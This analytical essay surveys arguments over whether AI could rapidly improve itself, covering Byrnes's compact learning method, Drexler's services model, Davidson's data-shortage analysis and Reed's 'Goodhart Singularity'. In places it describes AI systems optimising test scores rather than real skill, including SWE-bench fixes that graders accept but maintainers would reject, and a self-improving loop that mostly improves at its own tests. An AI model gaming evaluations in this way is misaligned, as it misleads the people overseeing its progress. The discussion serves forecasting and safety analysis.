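Yudkowsky used Go as a test case. Strong human players learn from teachers and from a huge number of recorded games, and not even the most talented person could reinvent all that knowledge alone. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players, started from recorded human games. AlphaGo Zero followed less than two years later. It was given the rules of Go but no human games and none of the hand-designed features that AlphaGo used. It played against itself, searching ahead for good moves. Its network learned to predict both the moves that the search selected and the eventual winner, and the improved network then made the next search stronger. Within three days, AlphaGo Zero played far better than any person.

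Yudkowsky concluded that a self-contained learner can surpass knowledge that a civilisation took centuries to accumulate. He saw no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" could not do the same with human knowledge of how to reason and do science. He added that humanity had developed this knowledge without aliens to learn from.

Hanson answered that Go has fixed rules and a perfect score. The rules let a program simulate millions of games, and the score shows for certain who won each one. A comment under *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) explains why such outside information matters. If a language model trains on a very large, unselected sample of its own output, it doesn't change, because it is already the best possible predictor of that output. AlphaGo Zero could improve by training on its own games because its search found better moves than the network alone would have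 chosen and every game had a definite result.

AI research has partial substitutes, such as software tests and a model's error in predicting text. But the 801 team found that raw test scores ranked its half-trained models wrongly, and a wrong score can steadily lead a self-taught system in the wrong direction. AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that a learner doesn't need human knowledge when it has a fast simulator and a reliable judge, but only weak evidence about subjects that lack them.

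Language models, the most general learners since AlphaGo Zero, got their breadth from training on human writing, which AlphaGo Zero did not use.

### Byrnes's compact learning method

Steven Byrnes (2025) gives the most ambitious recent version of Yudkowsky's position in *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which the human brain has and language models lack. He offers the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as proof that such a method exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he regards it as a single, nearly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The instructions for building it fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans later invented farming and rockets using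 the same design, without modification.

Byrnes argues that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly but ties them to what people already know. He thinks brains learn differently. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, and he doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would do the same. This partly answers Chollet's argument about feral children, although the children in Nicaragua had one another to communicate with.

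Byrnes expects that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level system and even train it from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation that went into training leading language models in 2022. A thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would be 2 × 10²². Once the method does anything that looks like a step towards general intelligence, he expects superintelligence after at most 30 more person-years of research and within two years, possibly in the same training run. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. In 2025 he guessed that the method would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

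These forecasts conflict with the content view. Lenat and Feigenbaum held that a system that knows little will learn slowly, but Byrnes expects one that starts with no knowledge to pass human level after perhaps a couple of weeks of training. Hanson expects progress to come from thousands of small insights spread across many developers, while Byrnes thinks one small group could achieve it.

They also disagree about what a selective system loses. Byrnes imagines a superintelligence whose training included nothing about cryptocurrency. After a day of reading and experimenting, it would understand the subject better than any human expert. If so, leaving a subject out of training delays the system by only a day when the subject turns out to matter, and premise 3 of the selectivity argument fails.

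Byrnes doesn't think the jump requires AI to do AI research at all. He explains this with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Most people who expect an explosion think optimisation power will grow as AI systems join the research. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to fall sharply once somebody finds the right method. He thinks the decisive step will already have happened by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, and that recursive self-improvement will only speed up the remaining progress.

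### How suddenly a new method would mature

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*, accepts much of this picture but expects a slower transition. The first working version of a new method will probably be inefficient, so it will produce useful results on a huge cluster well before it can on a gaming card. Developers can also combine it with language models and imitation of people, which would produce systems with abilities between useless and superhuman. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress either. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain most of how modern language models work, yet developing them took many years.

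Both sides cite Go as evidence. Byrnes compares his method to AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to go far beyond it. Between the 15th and 40th hours of training, one version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best. But Greenblatt notes that the final version used a larger network and much more training. He estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times more computation, and the field had needed many years to pass through the range of human skill.

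Byrnes replies in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the Transformer was one large advance in language models, and that later changes to the core algorithm have probably improved efficiency less than tenfold. He relies partly on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. A widely used estimate holds that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient over the same period, which suggests a long series of improvements that any new method would also have to go through. If researchers instead usually get close to the best a method can do soon after they find it, a brain-like method would mature quickly. Byrnes admits that he isn't an expert on this and that the analogy is not very strong evidence.

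The missing gains may have an explanation that is less favorable to this case. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements help more in larger training runs. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the design it replaced grows with scale. Small experiments would then understate the value of a new idea, so a search that relied on them could easily miss a good one. Byrnes's method would avoid this problem only if it needs as little computation as he thinks.

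### Whether the method exists, and who could find it

The human brain shows that a physical system can learn as people do, but not that it does so with a compact algorithm that AI lacks. The usual evidence for such an algorithm is how little data people need. A comment on *Scaling hypothesis 2* estimates that language models need three to six orders of magnitude more data than people, and that making the models bigger without limit would close the gap by only about one order of magnitude. *LLM catapult*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, lists the gap among the anomalies that have no good explanation.

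*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that the comparison is unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, roads and other people, much as a language model goes through pretraining before it learns a particular task. If this broad earlier experience explains most of the gap, there may be no missing algorithm to find, and the teenager's speed would be evidence for the content view.

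Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex for decades, and Byrnes himself says nobody knows how it works. If its learning method needs as little computing power as he thinks, people could have trained such a system years ago. A forecast he quotes in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* treats this as a major reason for scepticism. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions seldom go undiscovered for long, but he points to exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* sees no good reason to expect a better method within ten years, even if language models fall short. Another commenter replies that researchers have only recently been able to afford experiments on the necessary scale.

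For an intelligence explosion, it matters whether AI systems that lack the method could find it. Byrnes expects people to find it, with language models as useful tools. In the February 2026 interview, he no longer said that these models would "plateau", and he admitted that their abilities would have surprised him. But he still doubts that they can keep building new concepts on other new concepts indefinitely. He imagines millions of language models in a sealed box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore and no new training data. He doesn't think they would develop a science, as humanity did. A reader objected that human knowledge also grew because each generation taught the next, and that models could do the same by choosing training data for their successors. Byrnes answered that the models' mistakes would also enter the training data and accumulate.

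If he is wrong and current systems find the method, they will do it using the broad knowledge of neuroscience, mathematics and computing that they absorbed from human writing. Their successors might start with almost no knowledge, but the process would have needed broad knowledge to get that far.

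## The case that AI research can be automated before anything else

Byrnes thinks a new learning method could make most prior knowledge unnecessary. Others make the smaller claim that AI can take over AI research before other work. They accept that an AI would need to know a lot to do this, but mostly about AI research, and they expect it to learn other subjects afterwards.

### Research as a collection of services

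In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler divided AI research into tasks such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips. He thought these tasks were "loosely coupled" and that none of them "requires universal competence", so a different specialised system could do each one as a service to the others. A better training algorithm would improve the system that searches for network designs, which might then find a better design for the system that develops training algorithms. AI technology as a whole would improve recursively, though no single system would redesign itself. This process might produce a general-purpose agent, but Drexler thought it would not need one.

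He argues that automation will eventually cover all of AI research. He supposes that advances in AI will let machines do any human task, including the parts of AI research that people still do. The same argument applies to other human work, such as plumbing, so it gives no reason to expect AI research to be automated first.

A better reason to think AI research can be automated first is that it uses its own products. Drexler separates basic research, which yields algorithms, training methods and tools that go directly into more research, from applications such as self-driving cars, which don't. A system can improve training methods without knowledge of how a hospital will later use the trained model.

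Drexler also thinks that Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine confuses learning with competence. We call a child intelligent for what the child can learn, and an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, the scientist could still solve hard problems. People usually have both abilities, but AI developers routinely separate them by freezing a trained model and copying it to thousands of machines. A loop could therefore keep improving learning algorithms even if nothing in it knew any chemistry. Even with a perfect learning algorithm, a system would still need time and data to learn chemistry.

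On this view, selectivity should make the loop faster. When developers optimise a system for one task, they cut the computation it spends on everything else. Drexler, writing mainly about safety, joked that such components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". But if the supply of chips is fixed, developers can also use the computation they save to run more experiments.

However, Drexler thought that even a narrow task can benefit from broad knowledge. A translation program only turns one text into another, but it would do this better with knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. A module that translates chemistry textbooks could benefit from one trained on mathematics, and a module for the history of chemistry could use general history. For this reason, Drexler expected the best boundaries between specialised modules to be soft. If AI research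 is like translation, leaving out distant subjects would make a system somewhat worse at it, but his report gives no way to estimate how much.

His examples of automation in 2019 were narrow. They included programs from 2017 that searched for better training settings, optimisers and network designs, but people still had to define what each program should search through. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the language-model training newsletter Interconnects, a researcher recalls the great excitement over such programs between 2017 and 2022 and says that they never changed the job.

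Language models, which are about as broad as software gets, have changed how AI research is automated. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, Drexler still holds that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool". But he adds that language models offer a more integrated kind of generality, because they can understand a task, propose a solution, judge the results and operate other tools. The specialised tools he predicted exist, but a very broad model increasingly coordinates them. His model shows that most parts of the loop can be narrow, but it is less informative about the part that decides what the others should do.

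The tasks may also be less separable than he thought. The researcher in Interconnects expects AI agents to do well at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but thinks the best human researchers are valuable because they make many ideas work together. In the later stages of training, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. Tasks were also tightly linked in *No Second Run*, where the search for the faulty penalty term needed evidence from four teams.

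### Three kinds of data shortage

In a September 2026 article for Forethought, Davidson asks whether a loop confined to AI research would run out of data. He considers a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and training methods drive progress while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. He uses Herbie Bradley's distinction between the quantity, quality and coverage of data.

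| What runs short | Example | Before AI matches human AI researchers | During the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity: more data of a kind developers already have | More encyclopedia articles | Already limits the gains from larger pretraining runs | Not a significant problem |
| Quality: better demonstrations of the same skills | An expert's step-by-step solution to a hard problem | Already limits the same gains | Harder to improve beyond the best human work |
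| Coverage: skills or knowledge the data doesn't show | The steps in building a financial model, when existing data shows only finished ones | May require new data for many research tasks | New techniques have no human-written literature |

Davidson dates the start of the explosion from "AI-human parity", the point at which an AI company's systems, working without people, would make about as much research progress in a year as its human researchers would without any AI developed after 2020. The two groups have different strengths, so he guesses that together they might supply ten times as much thinking as the people alone. If thinking accounts for about half of research progress and computing power for the rest, software progress would be faster by a factor of the square root of ten, or roughly three. He estimates that overall AI progress, which also depends on hardware, would about double.

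Training datasets have grown enormously, but Davidson thinks faster software progress would not require them to grow faster still, because software progress consists of getting the same ability from less computation and less data. A project can also reuse the same data in every experiment, and it would not have enough chips to process training sets that kept growing by orders of magnitude. He allows for one large gain in the quantity of data. Reinforcement learning often gives a model a single score after hundreds or thousands of steps, and scoring the steps along the way would extract more data from each task.

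This answers the objection about quantity, but not a related one about computing power. Davidson accepts that if computing power stops growing, relying on improvements that work best in large training runs could "very plausibly" prevent a software intelligence explosion, an obstacle he counts as a shortage of chips.

He expects few other data problems because the company would be automating its own work. If a model were bad at some research task, its developers could watch it fail and build tests, demonstrations and practice environments for that task. A company trying to automate hospital work would first need access to a hospital. This access is probably the best reason to think AI research could be automated before most other work.

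### Beyond the best human data

Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the highest quality that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have made. A skilled undergraduate's demonstration falls below it, and a superintelligence's would be above it. Developers have been getting closer to the ceiling for years, first by filtering out poor web pages and then by hiring experts. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples.

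All of these methods extract skill that already exists. To go beyond that skill, AI systems have to create better examples than any they have seen. One way is to let a model think for a long time about a problem and then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. Another is to train models on hard problems, because it is often easier to set one and check the answer than to solve it. Human experts already build practice environments of this kind, so models can learn to do things their teachers can't.

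Both methods use scarce computation, so Davidson expects progress to slow when data quality passes the ceiling. The size of this effect is hard to judge. Much of the measured improvement in AI algorithms may have come from better data, in which case forecasts that extrapolate this improvement are too optimistic. But some fields have been close to the ceiling for a while. Davidson finds it plausible that software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, and if it hasn't, the ceiling can't matter very much.

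Davidson also considers how the data ceiling could support the case for acceleration. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, then past progress happened despite this growing difficulty. The difficulty would stop growing once AI passes the ceiling, so progress could accelerate more than the historical trend suggests. He thinks a single slowdown is more likely, because copying an expert's skill is quite different from inventing something better.

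### How the paradigm tax works

The coverage problem begins with AI systems' uneven abilities. Davidson expects that when they match human researchers, they will be faster, more numerous and far better read, but still worse at learning from a small amount of data. They can match people at AI research despite this weakness because they have so much human writing and code, and so many practice environments, to learn from.

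Then the AI systems start to change the methods. They might invent improvements to the Transformer as important as the mixture of experts, or replace the Transformer. They might write new programming languages and reorganise research. Each change makes some of the human-written material less useful. A system that was as good as people at the old methods may be worse than people at the new ones, even though an AI invented them. Inventing something doesn't guarantee understanding it well. Davidson points out that people understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917.

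A developer can address this paradigm tax by generating synthetic examples of the new technique, but models often learn less from synthetic data than from human data, and a mixture of the two often works better than synthetic data alone. The developer can also work on the underlying weakness, by improving sample efficiency or by making models better at learning from material they read during a task. Or it can avoid unfamiliar techniques. Davidson counts this last option as a drawback too, because the project would search a smaller range of ideas. A loop that was selective in this way would run smoothly while it refined the Transformer, but it might never find anything better.

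AI's disadvantage in learning new techniques ends when learning algorithms become good enough to master one from a modest amount of material. After that, AI might have an advantage, because no person has years of experience with a new technique, while thousands of copies of a model could practise it at once and pool what they learn.

Davidson would be surprised if data shortages made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement rather than a model result, and it covers only the period after parity. He concedes that a shortage of data may significantly delay the automation of AI research. Skills learned through reinforcement learning still transfer poorly between tasks. If that continues, developers might have to build practice environments, or record researchers' screens, for most of the varied tasks in AI research. His argument therefore supports a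 fast explosion much better than it supports an early one.

### Equal and growing delays

Davidson gives an example of how a loop can be slower at every step and still speed up. Without data shortages, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data shortages make each step take 50% longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

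The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the handicap staying equal. In an invented example, three successive improvements of equal size would take 12, 6 and 3 months without any delay.

| Delay | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 | 3 |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 18 | 9 | 4.5 |
| The delay factor starts at 1.5 and multiplies by 1.5 at each step | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
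| The delay factor starts at 2.5 and multiplies by 2.5 at each step | 30 | 37.5 | 46.9 |
| Every step takes three extra months | 15 | 9 | 6 |

With a constant factor, acceleration survives intact. With a factor that multiplies by 2.5, it never begins, and each step takes longer than the last. If s is the length of each undelayed step as a fraction of the one before, and g is the number by which the delay factor multiplies between steps, progress accelerates only when

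s × g < 1

Here s is 1/2, so acceleration continues as long as g is below 2. In Davidson's example s is 1/4, so acceleration would stop only if g exceeded 4.

A handicap that grows more slowly can still matter. If each undelayed step took half as long as the one before, without end, the whole series would take 24 months. A constant factor of 1.5 would stretch this to 36 months. A factor that starts at 1.5 and grows by 50% at every step would stretch it to 72 months, even though each step would still be faster than the last. That is three times the original length and well outside Davidson's estimate.

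The paradigm tax could plausibly grow for a while. The first technique that AI invents will be one new part in a system that people have otherwise described in detail. Several inventions later, the network design, the programming language and the way of organising experiments might all be new, and human writing would help with none of them. The tax would stop growing once none of the human literature was useful any more. It could stop sooner if sample efficiency improved quickly, and the loop would include research on sample efficiency. Davidson's equal handicap is reasonable if those gains roughly keep up with the loss of human material, but he has no measurements showing that they would.

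The need for research taste could also make the handicap grow. The essay *You can’t skip exploration* treats taste as capital that loses value faster the faster a field moves, because good intuitions about last year's methods may be wrong about this year's. A reader commenting on the Forethought article gives this as a reason to doubt that progress could accelerate on fixed hardware before AI learns about as efficiently as people do. The AI's own discoveries would keep changing the field, so a slow learner would never catch up.

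Faster research also produces more experience to learn from, so the loss isn't inevitable. It depends on how many experiments a system needs to develop good intuitions about a new method. If that number stays the same and the experiments can't be run much faster, every step includes a fixed wait, as in the last row of the table. Progress then speeds up at first but levels off, because the wait takes up a growing share of each step and no step ever takes less than three months.

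The researcher in Interconnects expects losses to increase for a different reason: leading models get more complex as they improve. Extra AI agents would help less and less, because copies of similar models tend to suggest similar ideas. A person can usefully direct three or four agents, and a few people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 good tasks a day. The essay predicts "lossy self-improvement", with progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential. These difficulties are real, but the undelayed figures may already include some of them. A forecast based on past progress reflects how hard it has been to find new ideas as the field grew more complicated, so only difficulties beyond that historical pattern should count as an additional slowdown.

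### Experience that nobody wrote down

Reed, who objects to an earlier part of the case, told Transformer that much of the knowledge AI research uses exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Even a more sample-efficient model can't learn from data that doesn't exist. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to learn from them would fail, and such delays would add up to years.

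Chipmaking is a poor example for a software intelligence explosion, which by definition proceeds without many new chips. Reed's point applies better to running the computing clusters that train models, because a software explosion still needs them. Anthropic reports that when a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which the company says would normally take two or three days. An AI system can apparently recover some unwritten knowledge by investigating the machine. But this was a single case that Anthropic chose to publish, and a fault that the system can reproduce on demand is easier to learn about than a decision whose results take months to appear.

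Taste is harder to acquire in this way. According to *You can’t skip exploration*, some principles of good research transfer between fields, such as planning for surprising results, but researchers learn what counts as surprising from experience in the field. Even experts almost always need time to become familiar with a new subject. AI systems could pick up some taste from laboratory notes and interviews, though people usually learn more by doing research than by reading about it. To go further, the systems would have to run experiments and learn from the results. They could share everything they observed and spend much longer thinking about each result, so they might eventually surpass human experts.

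If taste is this specific, Reed's objection gives little support to the claim that self-improvement needs broad knowledge. To get a feel for training language models, a system needs more experience of AI research, the one subject the narrow strategy already concentrates on. It can't get that feel by reading about chemistry, or even by doing it. The objection supports a delay caused by too little depth in AI research.

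The length of the delay depends partly on how quickly developers can turn expertise into training data. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments for leading AI developers, including ones that teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions. He told Transformer that designing these takes specialists in attacking AI systems, that there are "only so many" of the best ones to hire, and that developers who rush the work will "just produce slop".

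There are some signs that models can learn research judgement, though they seldom improve on good human choices. Anthropic took 129 moments from its own research sessions when a person had made a choice that led the work off course. It showed its models only the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion from the company's best model of November 2025 to the person's choice 51% of the time. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the person's choice had been a strong one, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

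Later reports offer similar evidence. In August, Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, described early signs of scientific taste in an openly available model that the company Inherent had trained to work as a scientist. In September, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern that could do tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. The tasks were well defined, and people still directed the work. OpenAI aims to build a full automated researcher by March 2028.

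Anthropic also replies that AI may not need much research taste. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. If choosing directions is only a few per cent of the work, people can keep doing that while AI does the rest.

This would make research much faster, but the parts that didn't speed up would limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). If choosing directions took 5% of the total time, research would go at most 20 times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. To go faster, people would have to choose more quickly, or AI would have to acquire the judgement it lacked.

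## The case that self-improvement needs contact with the real world

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance group GovAI, doubts that AI that took over AI research and became superhuman at it would soon become superhuman at everything else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, from May 2026, he predicts that a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers, largely cut off from the economy, won't work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a Fortune 500 company. He thinks that getting good at solving problems requires a source of problems, and that the only source is slow, difficult work in the real world.

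### Models get good at what they practise

Reed starts by observing that AI abilities are uneven. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but be nowhere near able to practise law, and it can still lose at noughts and crosses. If models were building up one general ability, they should improve more evenly, so he concludes that they become good at whatever they get to practise. Mechanize, which builds practice environments, says that each one takes one engineer a week and fixes one observed failure. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) says the industry that makes such material is now worth about $10 billion. Companies in this industry divide the economy into workflows as narrow as cross-border leveraged buyouts and hire an expert in each to design the tasks and the scoring. Reed admits that models may generalise from this practice better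 than he thinks, but he would expect AI companies to have demonstrated it by now.

Davidson accepts much of this. In his Forethought article, he expects training during a software intelligence explosion to concentrate on AI research, related subjects such as mathematics and cybersecurity, and general skills such as using a computer. Ability at less related work may improve much more slowly, and he doesn't expect the resulting model to be able to do every job immediately. But he thinks the explosion only has to produce a good learning algorithm, because learning algorithms carry over to new subjects even when trained models don't. Evolution shaped the human way of learning for hunting on the savanna, and people later used it to learn string theory. Similarly, a physicist who can't treat patients could have learned medicine with the same brain.

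The Transformer's spread from text to images and robot control is weaker support for Davidson's argument than it seems, because the design still needed large amounts of data in each new area. Davidson's argument requires data efficiency to transfer too. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel points out that robots still can't do complex, open-ended tasks after millions of hours of demonstrations, while a person can learn to operate the same robot remotely within hours. The human brain is a better example, since it learns both physics and medicine from little data. However, brains evolved in the physical world and later turned out to handle abstract work, whereas Davidson's argument requires a method developed mostly on digital work to handle the physical world.

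### Text about work and records of work

The usual answer to a shortage of data is better sample efficiency. Reed doubts that AI developers have a strong record of improving it, but his main objection is that the relevant data for most tasks doesn't exist, at least in a form that a company could train on. Without that data, even an algorithm that needs only a thousandth as much would have nothing to learn from.

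Although people have written about nearly everything, Reed argues that most of this writing describes work without being a record of it. A program on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, is the product of somebody's programming, so a model that learns to predict such text is learning to program. But a model could predict every word of a president's biography without learning how to win an election. Reed compares learning from such descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Another of his examples is the card game Dominion, which has plenty of strategy advice online. Claude writes persuasively about the game but isn't very good at it, and Reed blames training that rewards advice that looks good over strategies that win.

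He suggests imagining how coding models would have developed without the internet, and guesses that people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours producing the training material. He argues that most occupations are in that position today.

The contrast is a matter of degree, because contracts, court judgments and company accounts are also products of work. But they leave out most of the steps, and those steps matter, as in Davidson's example of the financial models.

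Davidson would have people make the missing data. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras on their heads. After four months, the AI would have

1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333 years

of experience, which he gives as 300. He expects AI to learn at least as efficiently as people by then, so this would be several careers' worth. Where a skill is specific to one role, the AI would have to shadow the person who does it, as an apprentice does, and that would take longer.

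Reed considers a similar plan, in which an AI company builds factories and pays the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this may well happen, but he counts it as contact with the real world, and he expects the cost and time involved to determine how fast AI progresses. Both men think an AI must see a job before it can master it, but they disagree about whether that takes months or many years.

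Davidson's figure is most convincing for work that gives quick results, such as answering customers or preparing tax returns. Three hundred years of recordings made over four months would contain no project longer than four months, so they would show thousands of managers making decisions but very few of the eventual consequences. They would also show only what people chose to do, and to do better, an AI would need to know how the alternatives would have turned out. Old company records could fill some of these gaps, but for long projects Reed makes a good case that experience has to come in sequence.

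### Goodhart's law and the trouble with simulation

If real experience is slow to collect, an AI could try to practise in simulations. Reed doubts this would work, first because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A test score normally rises with the skill it is supposed to measure, but a system that tries hard enough to raise the score also finds ways unrelated to the skill.

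Reed gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software. The people who maintain that software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept, so a developer could raise the score without producing more usable code. An isolated AI would face a bigger problem, because it would be writing tests for skills it didn't understand. It might design a new training method, see its successor do better at running a simulated restaurant, and have no way to check whether the successor could run a real one. After many rounds, it would appear to be approaching superintelligence while mostly getting better at its own tests, which Reed calls a Goodhart Singularity.

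His second reason is more speculative, and he says he isn't sure he fully understands it. It comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that markets reveal information that no planner has. People show what they value by choosing, and they haven't yet made any choices about a product that doesn't exist, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator would have no data on those choices. Reed compares the problem to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning each game, but within about five minutes the game no longer matches his plans.

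This argument about preferences applies equally to people. Entrepreneurs don't know what customers will want either, so they launch something, watch what happens and adjust. By this argument, even a superintelligence can't know in advance what will sell, so it would have to do the same. But the argument doesn't imply that it would need as many attempts as people do, and it could run many at once.

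Goodhart's law is a more serious problem for Davidson, since the AI needs some way to choose between learning algorithms. Reed anticipates the reply that an AI needn't know everything before it leaves the data centre if it can learn very quickly afterwards. He answers that the researchers couldn't tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems, which evolution had.

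Davidson proposes that a company measure transfer directly. It would develop a learning method on one group of digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then test how well the method learned very different ones, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and "byzantine government IT systems", along with a few real-world tasks. It would keep revising the method until it transferred well. He argues that a method that transfers between such different tasks will probably also transfer to physical work. Evolution was not directed at such transfer and still produced brains capable of it, so a company that can measure transfer should find it easier to achieve.

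These tests are much harder to game than a fixed exam, because the system is scored on how fast it learns something unfamiliar. But they become less useful with reuse. Once a project has revised its method in response to results on an accounting package, that package has effectively become part of the training. AI can keep producing new digital tasks, but they can all be restarted easily after a failure, while real work often can't be restarted at all. A method could come to depend on restarting without anyone noticing.

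Transformer illustrates the problem with a case study of self-driving cars by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They found that the cars followed a development path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical concerns limited how quickly the system could learn from each round. This is good evidence about the learning methods that car companies have used, but weaker evidence about a method that learns to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager does. Davidson's few real-world tests would therefore matter more than all the digital ones, and they are the part of his plan that depends on the real-world contact Reed thinks is indispensable.

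### Slow spread is not the same as no start

Reed accepts that AI can improve AI. He opens the essay by saying that AI systems are starting to build themselves, and he treats coding as the clear exception to the shortage of data. An AI company also uses its own coding tools, so it finds out directly whether they work. The essay is compatible with several years of accelerating AI research during which medicine, management and weapons design advance much more slowly.

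His objection about unwritten experience is stronger. He told Transformer that the need for data will slow the explosion itself, and added that finding new paradigms is probably "precisely the kind of thing" that even a very good automated researcher would be worse at. He is still predicting a delay, and he doesn't argue in either version that the loop can't begin.

On the question of breadth, most of the essay therefore shows only that a system needs experience of many kinds of work to be superhuman at all of them. Reed's reply about learning algorithms goes further. If nobody can identify an efficient general learner without varied problems from outside, a loop confined to AI research might keep refining what it has and miss the discovery Davidson is counting on. Reed gives this point only a paragraph, and the transfer tests are a fairly good answer to it, since varied problems don't all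 have to come from customers.

### Bradley's version and Patel's change of mind

Reed credits earlier versions of his view to Herbie Bradley and Dwarkesh Patel. He quotes Bradley's objection to treating an AI lab as "a black box separate from the world" that can produce superintelligence without depending on anything outside it. Bradley also suggests that the tasks in an economy may change as AI takes some of them over. If AI starts doing half of an accountant's job, the other half may soon change too, and the previous year's recordings will be partly out of date. Davidson's learner could watch again, but only with continuing access to the work.

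Reed thinks the economy would hold an intelligence explosion back, but Patel argued that deploying AI throughout the economy could produce one. In an essay on his forecasts, Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he said that language models are less useful than people because they don't improve on the job. He compared correcting them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Copies of such a system could then do different jobs and pool what they learned, so one AI would in effect learn every job in the world. It might become superintelligent without any further progress in algorithms, which Patel called a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

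In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel doubted the plan to automate AI research first. He found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher that couldn't learn as well as a child would work out how to build one that could. He also noticed that AI companies were paying to train models in skills that an AI researcher hardly needs, such as making PowerPoint slides. This suggested to him that the companies expected models to keep generalising poorly.

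Ryan Greenblatt had already answered part of this in a comment on the 2025 forecasts. He expected AI to use far more data, practice and computation than people do, and so to automate AI research fully before it matched the best human learners. He thought matching them would also have dramatic effects. He put the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. A system that learned as efficiently as a person could then have more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth of learning.

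Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

Some of his reasons come from inside AI companies. The evaluation organisation METR had concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most had increased their daily use of coding agents from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 over one summer.

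Progress in mathematics also strongly influenced Patel's view. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. About a month before he wrote, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. He accepts that AI has shown little sign of generating profound new questions in mathematics, but he thinks this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand something whereas AI companies mainly want a training method that works. A persistent system that knows many neighbouring fields can find such a method by combining existing ideas. This approach might even have produced the Transformer, since the researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier.

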